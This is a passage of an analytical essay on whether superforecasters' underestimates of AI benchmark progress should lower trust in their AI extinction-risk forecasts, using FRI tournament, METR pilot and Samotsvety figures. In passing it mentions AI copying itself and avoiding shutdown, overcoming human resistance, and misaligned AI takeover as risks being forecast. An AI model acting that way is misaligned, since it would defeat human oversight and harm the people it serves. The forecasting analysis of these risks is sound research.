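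A long time horizon on METR's tests doesn't mean that AI can do equally long tasks at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test results may therefore have been less wrong about how much real work AI can do.

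Superforecasters have made their boldest AI predictions about forecasting itself. FRI's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes FRI's finding that superforecasters were the most optimistic group on the panel about AI forecasting, with a median date of 2028 for AI to beat their score. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that FRI announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. Although matching them is not the same as beating them, the announcement suggests that 2028 was also too late.

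## Whether an error about AI progress carries over to extinction risk

Superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, which is a good reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less. This should lower trust in their extinction forecasts only if both kinds of forecast draw on the same knowledge or share the same mistakes.

### The argument for ignoring the low figure

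Some people who work on AI safety think that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deferring to people makes sense only if they have a good record on the subject itself, belong to a field that reliably selects people for being right about it, often make arguments about it that prove correct, or are honest and much more intelligent than oneself.
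2. Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, because they have greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks.
3. They don't meet the other conditions either. Forecasting contests select for being right less strictly than mathematics does, superforecasters' arguments about AI are mostly weak, and doing well in a contest is no sign of vastly greater intelligence.
4. Their forecasts of AI risk therefore deserve almost no weight.

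Superforecasters underpredicted AI progress on benchmarks, and they also guessed too low on AI companies' revenue for 2026. But the argument against deferring to them sets a standard that probably no one meets on extinction risk. Such a forecast depends on technical progress, how governments regulate AI, and how quickly people adopt it, and no one has shown skill at predicting all three.

People who favor some deference to forecasters accept that underpredicting the benchmarks should lower trust in superforecasters and raise it in those who did better. They dispute how much, since someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether AI will kill everyone. They also warn that the lack of a proven expert doesn't make one's own opinion the best guide, and that an average of several partly independent opinions is usually safer.

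The two sides also disagree about base rates. Superforecasters often point out that new technologies have very rarely threatened humanity's survival. Critics answer that specific arguments about superintelligence outweigh this history. The superforecasters' defenders think this is circular, because the two sides disagree about how good those arguments are. The critics reply that they accept the use of base rates but think superforecasters chose the wrong one, since superintelligent AI would be more like the arrival of a smarter species than like another invention. They add that it is legitimate to decide whether to trust people by judging their arguments for oneself.

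That is a fair answer from someone who already accepts the comparison with a new species, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the comparison. Superforecasters' underprediction of AI benchmarks is only weak evidence for it, because an ordinary technology can also improve faster than expected.

Superforecasters may know more than AI experts about part of the question. To wipe out humanity, an AI would probably have to overcome human resistance. AI researchers have no special knowledge of weapons or of how governments respond to threats, whereas superforecasters became known for forecasting international politics. But those forecasts were about human governments over periods of less than a year. The outcome of a struggle with an AI would depend heavily on the AI's abilities, and experts have a better record of forecasting those.

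### How far the AI results should shift trust

Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how far the four AI results in the 2022 tournament should shift trust from superforecasters to experts. Experts gave each result a higher probability than superforecasters did, by a factor of about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, these factors multiply to about 65. If they were a single surprise, only one factor counts, and the total is between 2 and 4.

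Suppose someone began with odds of 4 to 1 that superforecasters understood AI better than the experts did. A factor of 65 would turn that into odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of the experts. A factor of 3 would leave them still slightly favouring the superforecasters, at 4 to 3.

Both factors are probably a little too high, because the percentages are for a result at least as good as the real one, which credits the experts for expecting even higher scores that didn't occur. The comparison also covers only the two groups' forecasts of AI progress, and a person could forecast progress correctly but still be wrong about extinction.

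Even if trust based on AI progress forecasts carried over completely to extinction risk, the effect on an extinction forecast would be limited. The person who started at four to one in favor of the superforecasters might have used those weights to average their 0.38% with the AI experts' 3%, which gives 0.9%. If the AI results multiplied the experts' relative weight by 3, the average would rise to 1.5%. If they multiplied it by 65, it would rise to 2.8%. This kind of evidence could not raise the average above the experts' 3%, so an estimate of 10% or more needs other support.

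### Separating AGI from what follows it

Another way to estimate the effect is to split the extinction forecast into two parts:

P(extinction from AI by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2100)

If AI can't cause extinction without AGI, dividing superforecasters' extinction forecast by their probability of AGI gives the risk they would assign if AGI were certain. Their extinction forecast in 2022 was 0.38%. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026, their median probability of AGI by 2100 was 80%, which gives a risk of about 0.48%. The risk is 0.51% if we instead use the 74.8% probability that superforecasters gave in 2022 to Bostrom affirming by 2100 that AGI exists. So even if superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt AGI, correcting that error would raise their extinction forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points.

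Longer arguments for AI risk include even more steps after AI becomes capable. Hadshar quotes one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building the relevant kind of AI would become possible and affordable. Later steps concerned the incentives to use such systems, how hard it would be to stop them seeking power, and how much damage they would do. Benchmark scores are poor evidence about most of these. Raising the 65% to 100% and leaving the other estimates unchanged increases the 5% to only 7.7%.

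The size of the effect depends on how likely superforecasters initially thought AGI was. In the survey after the tournament, they gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. When they assumed it would happen, their extinction forecast rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%, compared with an increase of about a third in the calculation above.

The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. If respondents took the later question literally, their answer should be compared with their tournament forecast for extinction from all causes. That forecast was also 1%, so the assumption of AGI did not change their estimate. They may well have had only AI in mind, but their answers don't show whether they did.

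### Why the limit may not hold

The small increase to about 0.5% depends on the assumption that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But if AGI arrives earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so the extra century added two percentage points. At that rate, AGI arriving thirty years earlier would add about 0.6 percentage points.

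Fast progress would also leave less time to prepare. In the tournament, teams with low forecasts argued that AI safety was a growing field and that AI could help with the work. Teams with high forecasts argued that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI, and that a rapid takeoff might allow only a few attempts to get safety right. Whenever AI capabilities advance faster than expected, the second argument becomes stronger, unless safety research has sped up as well.

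The AI experts may have worried more than superforecasters about a lack of time. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put the risk at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, which suggests they expected most of the danger soon after AGI arrived. Yet neither group seems to have thought a more explosive transition would be worse. When asked to assume that in some year by 2070 the world economy would grow to at least 15% above its previous peak, superforecasters again gave 1% and 3%, while the AI experts' figures fell to 3% and 5%.

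It isn't safe to rely heavily on these answers. Hadshar found that superforecasters in the same survey gave such growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although a later deadline can't make it less likely.

The limit also fails if the same habit of mind lowered both parts of the forecast. Someone who expects the world to change slowly will tend to doubt both that AGI is near and that it could change the world drastically once it arrives. One participating superforecaster recalled that many others had suspected recent AI progress was hype, and guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century. If superforecasters understated the risk given AGI by a factor of three, roughly the factor by which they fell short of experts on the AI questions, then 0.5% should have been 1.5%.

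### Accuracy and worry in the tournament

If such a habit were strong, participants who forecast the near future well should have held different views on extinction from those who forecast it badly. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' risk forecasts for 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and the risk forecasts were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

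This is FRI's main evidence that short-run accuracy does little to show who is right about extinction risk. It counts equally against dismissing the low forecasts because of the benchmark results and supporting them by citing superforecasters' general skill.

However, the test pooled AI questions with those on hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and everything else that had resolved, and FRI's summary doesn't report accuracy on the AI questions separately. That accuracy is what matters here, since someone could be good at forecasting AI and mediocre at forecasting the rest.

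A separate test would probably have been inconclusive, because four closely related questions are too few to measure one person's skill. Luck in the scores makes correlations with skill look weaker than they are. For example, if a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

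Experts were more worried about AI than superforecasters and more accurate about its progress, which is some evidence that the error carries over to extinction risk. But this is only one comparison, and the groups differed in many other ways, including how FRI recruited them. More resolved questions may not help, because Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and short-run scores can't distinguish between people who made similar short-run forecasts.

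### Assuming faster progress

A more direct approach is to ask both groups to assume rapid AI progress and see whether they still disagree. METR and FRI tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by combining growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

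The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. That one assumption removed most of their disagreement about the pace of progress.

The disagreement between superforecasters and experts about consequences narrowed much less. The pilot covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. Superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Superforecasters doubted that anyone could build power plants fast enough to double energy use, even with advanced AI, and some thought a doubling would require nuclear fusion. People who expect a doubling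 imagine robots that copy themselves and build solar panels in space.

These results suggest that correcting superforecasters' views on AI progress would leave most of their disagreement with experts about its effects in place. But the two groups may have imagined different progress. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. The sample was also very small, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Superforecasters in the pilot gave a median 0.15% chance of extinction by 2100, but this was an intuitive impression that FRI did not ask them to develop into a full forecast.

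FRI had studied the disagreement at greater length in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts, so they were not typical of AI researchers. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe here included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

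Unfamiliarity with the arguments for worrying about AI can't explain the result here, although critics sometimes report that superforecasters they have talked to barely know those arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Both groups also expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's risk forecast by its forecast for advanced AI, as above, shows where they differed. The tournament's figures are included for comparison, although it used different definitions and dividing medians gives only an approximate result.

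| Group | Advanced AI by 2100 | Catastrophe or extinction by 2100 | Implied risk given advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 74.8% | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| Tournament AI experts | 87% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 90% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | 88% | 20% | 23% |

The 2023 groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive, but their estimates of the risk if it did differed by a factor of about 170.

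Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities mattered less to them. Several answers together might narrow the gap further, and people may misjudge how they will react to evidence they haven't yet seen. Still, neither side thought its view of extinction depended much on the kind of result that superforecasters later got wrong.

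Their longer-range forecasts give more reason to think that an error about speed matters. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. If the sceptics were right about the eventual danger but wrong by centuries about the pace, much of that 30% risk would fall in this century, and their 0.12% forecast for the century would be far too low.

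### Skilled forecasters who see more danger

Some good forecasters give high estimates of AI risk. In September 2022, members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an AI could take over without killing that many people, but the Samotsvety members were clearly more pessimistic.

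It isn't obvious which estimate deserves more trust. Samotsvety's estimate came from 13 people who probably knew more about AI, while the tournament had 88 superforecasters and paid them for predicting one another's views. Samotsvety gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, close to the tournament superforecasters' 74.8% for AGI, so these two groups also disagreed mainly about what would happen after such AI arrived.
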